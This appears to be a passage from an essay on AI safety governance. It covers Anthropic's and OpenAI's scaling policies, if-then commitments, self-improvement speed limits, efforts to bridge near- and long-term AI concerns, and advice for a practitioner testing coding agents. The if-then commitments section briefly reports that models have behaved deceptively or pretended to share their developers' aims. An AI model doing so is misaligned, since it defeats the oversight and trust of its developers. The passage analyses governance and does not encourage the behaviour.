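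Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The new policy's lead developer wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they had pushed for the change for about a year and thought some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its word.

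Karnofsky foresaw the problem in his Carnegie Endowment paper, writing that voluntary commitments would not stop companies "from racing toward large commercial opportunities" in the long run and that the method would eventually need regulation. He suggested that, until then, the commitments include escape clauses for a company whose less careful rivals were about to overtake it. He has since joined Anthropic and works on the design of this policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*.

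A promise with an escape clause can still restrain a company more than deleting the promise would. OpenAI has reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. But it has promised to confirm this rigorously, publicly acknowledge the change, and remain more protective than the rival. Outsiders can check whether it keeps at least some of these commitments.

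A company can also weaken a threshold without withdrawing it, by deciding as each new model approaches it that the danger starts at a higher level of capability. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes a check on this. Its author asks what people would have written in 2020 and suggests they might have promised to pause if an AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things, or come close, so the author thinks companies should pause now. Nobody knows what people would have promised, though, and hindsight can distort the guess. A trigger as broad as "deceptive behaviour" would also cover a chatbot's trivial lie. But the exercise would show a company how far its idea of an unacceptable risk has moved.

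Nine months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January 2027 to improve security and alignment, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving over a hundred more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he wanted to go slowly enough to be safe. Anthropic evidently didn't need a pledge to make this delay, but without one it can choose how long the delay lasts.

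Amodei also wants laws to include a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Mynavi News reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day wait, during which it may still use the model for safety and security research. A speed limit makes sense only if an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility, so it depends more directly on speculation than a limit on cyberattacks does.

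The effect of such a wait would depend on how fast AI was already improving. OpenAI's example of four weeks per generation, a fifth of the earlier time, implies 20 weeks in 2024. If no work on the next generation took place during the wait, the time between generations would be multiplied as follows:

| Time per generation without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
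| 20 weeks | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 weeks | 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 |

The rule would therefore cause little delay at the pace of 2024, but it would slow progress considerably if the pace increased fivefold. In practice the effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working on the next generation in the meantime.

### Proposals to join near-term and long-term work

If-then commitments divide the work by threat. Well before companies published any thresholds, other writers had begun trying to close the gap between people who study present AI and those who study future AI.

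Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, argued in *Reconciliation between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that the division between these factions was less important than the one between people who build AI for its intellectual interest and people who build it to benefit society. Both factions belong in the second group, so he wanted them to work together on changing researchers' norms, on techniques that would make any AI more beneficial, and on policies that would cover all AI. He expected that emphasising present AI would often help, because more researchers and policymakers were interested in it.

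Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked on the future of AI at Cambridge, discussed how current and future concerns about AI are connected in *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns about AI* (2019). Rules and institutions that people create for present systems may still be in place when far more powerful systems arrive. For instance, a hospital regulator that learns to inspect software well will have staff and procedures to build on.

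Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone objected to the labels "near-term" and "long-term." In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), they showed that people use "long-term" to mean four different things: that a project concerns more capable AI, that its effects lie far in the future, that those effects are uncertain, or that they are extreme. The trial by Hong and colleagues fits only the last two meanings, because it studied existing models and a harm that could happen soon but was uncertain and extreme. Calling the trial either "near-term" or "long-term" would hide most of what matters about it.

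These proposals leave people disagreeing about superintelligence. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas accepted this in *Bridging the Gap* (2021) and borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people who hold incompatible theories can still support the same practical measure for their own reasons. For example, a campaigner against biased software and a researcher worried about rogue AI could both back a law requiring companies to report serious incidents, without first agreeing on whether a singularity is coming.

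Such agreements are useful when a measure serves both purposes. They help less when a laboratory can afford to hire only one person and must choose between a specialist in hospital software and a specialist in self-improving AI.

### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject planning for superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the whole factory, which took a generation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, however fast researchers invent new methods. They also expect people to stay in control by using and extending familiar tools such as audits, monitoring and limits on what software may do.

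They also doubt that developers can make a model safe without safeguards outside it. A model that writes a persuasive email usually has no information about whether the user is a salesman or a fraudster, so the best protection against fraud is email filters and banks' checks. They call their general aim resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb failures and recover. They don't think policymakers can simply compromise with people who fear superintelligence, because restricting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies' defences.

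They still favor resilience in their later writing, but they have found much common ground with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who wrote the AI 2027 scenario. The two groups published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* together in late 2025. Both accepted that alignment is unsolved and that audits and transparency help. They also agreed that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, which is roughly the agreement that Stix and Maas had proposed.

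OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports both sides. Many of its new precautions were ordinary computer security. Engineers isolated untrusted code, cut off unnecessary internet access and removed standing permissions, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have advised. But OpenAI released its first model at the High cyber level in February and designated one as Critical in September. Hospitals may take decades to reorganise around AI, but attackers can use a new model the day it becomes available. Resilience works against them only if defenders can repair their systems equally fast, and OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber abilities partly to give defenders a head start.

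### What to do on Monday

Suppose a practitioner tests coding agents for a company that sells them. None of these writers gave instructions for her particular job, but their advice suggests different ways to start the week:

| Whose advice | Monday's task |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Write a test for a dangerous ability the agent doesn't yet have, and get managers to agree what they will do if it passes |
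| Baum | Pick a fault that harms users now and would also matter in a stronger agent |
| Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh | Find out which of this week's decisions later teams will inherit, such as what the company records about each run |
| Prunkl and Whittlestone | Describe each proposed project by capability, timing, certainty and severity before ranking them |
| Stix and Maas | Find a measure that colleagues on both sides support, such as reporting incidents, and get the company to adopt it |
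| Narayanan and Kapoor | Cut the agent's permissions and help to protect the systems it could damage |

She could do several of these in one week. Recording every action the agent took with its tools would help catch current faults, provide data for a later test and make incidents easier to report.

The advice conflicts when she has one day left. Karnofsky would have her spend it on the test for an ability the agent lacks, because a good test may take her months to build. Narayanan and Kapoor would tell her to spend it protecting real systems, which is worthwhile whether or not the agent ever acquires the ability. Baum prefers to focus on present AI, so he would probably agree with them, but for practical reasons.

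They would also disagree about an unclear result. If the agent comes close to a threshold, Karnofsky's buffer requires the company to act as though the danger were near, even if that delays the release. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask who the delay hurts, since defenders can use the same agent to find and repair flaws. The disagreement grows if the company wants to publish the agent's weights, because it can't recall them afterwards. Karnofsky leaves open whether a given threshold should rule out publication, but he thinks some might. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about only a few companies having the best models.

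She can resolve part of this by asking whether anyone could repair the damage in time. When an agent finds a flaw in a browser, engineers can often fix it within days, so money for defenders may do more good than a long delay. Nobody can withdraw a virus once it has begun to spread, so a threshold set in advance is much more valuable there. Karnofsky recommends if-then commitments mainly for risks where prevention is an important part of the answer, so the two approaches still conflict over cases in between, such as an attack on a power grid that would take engineers several weeks to repair.
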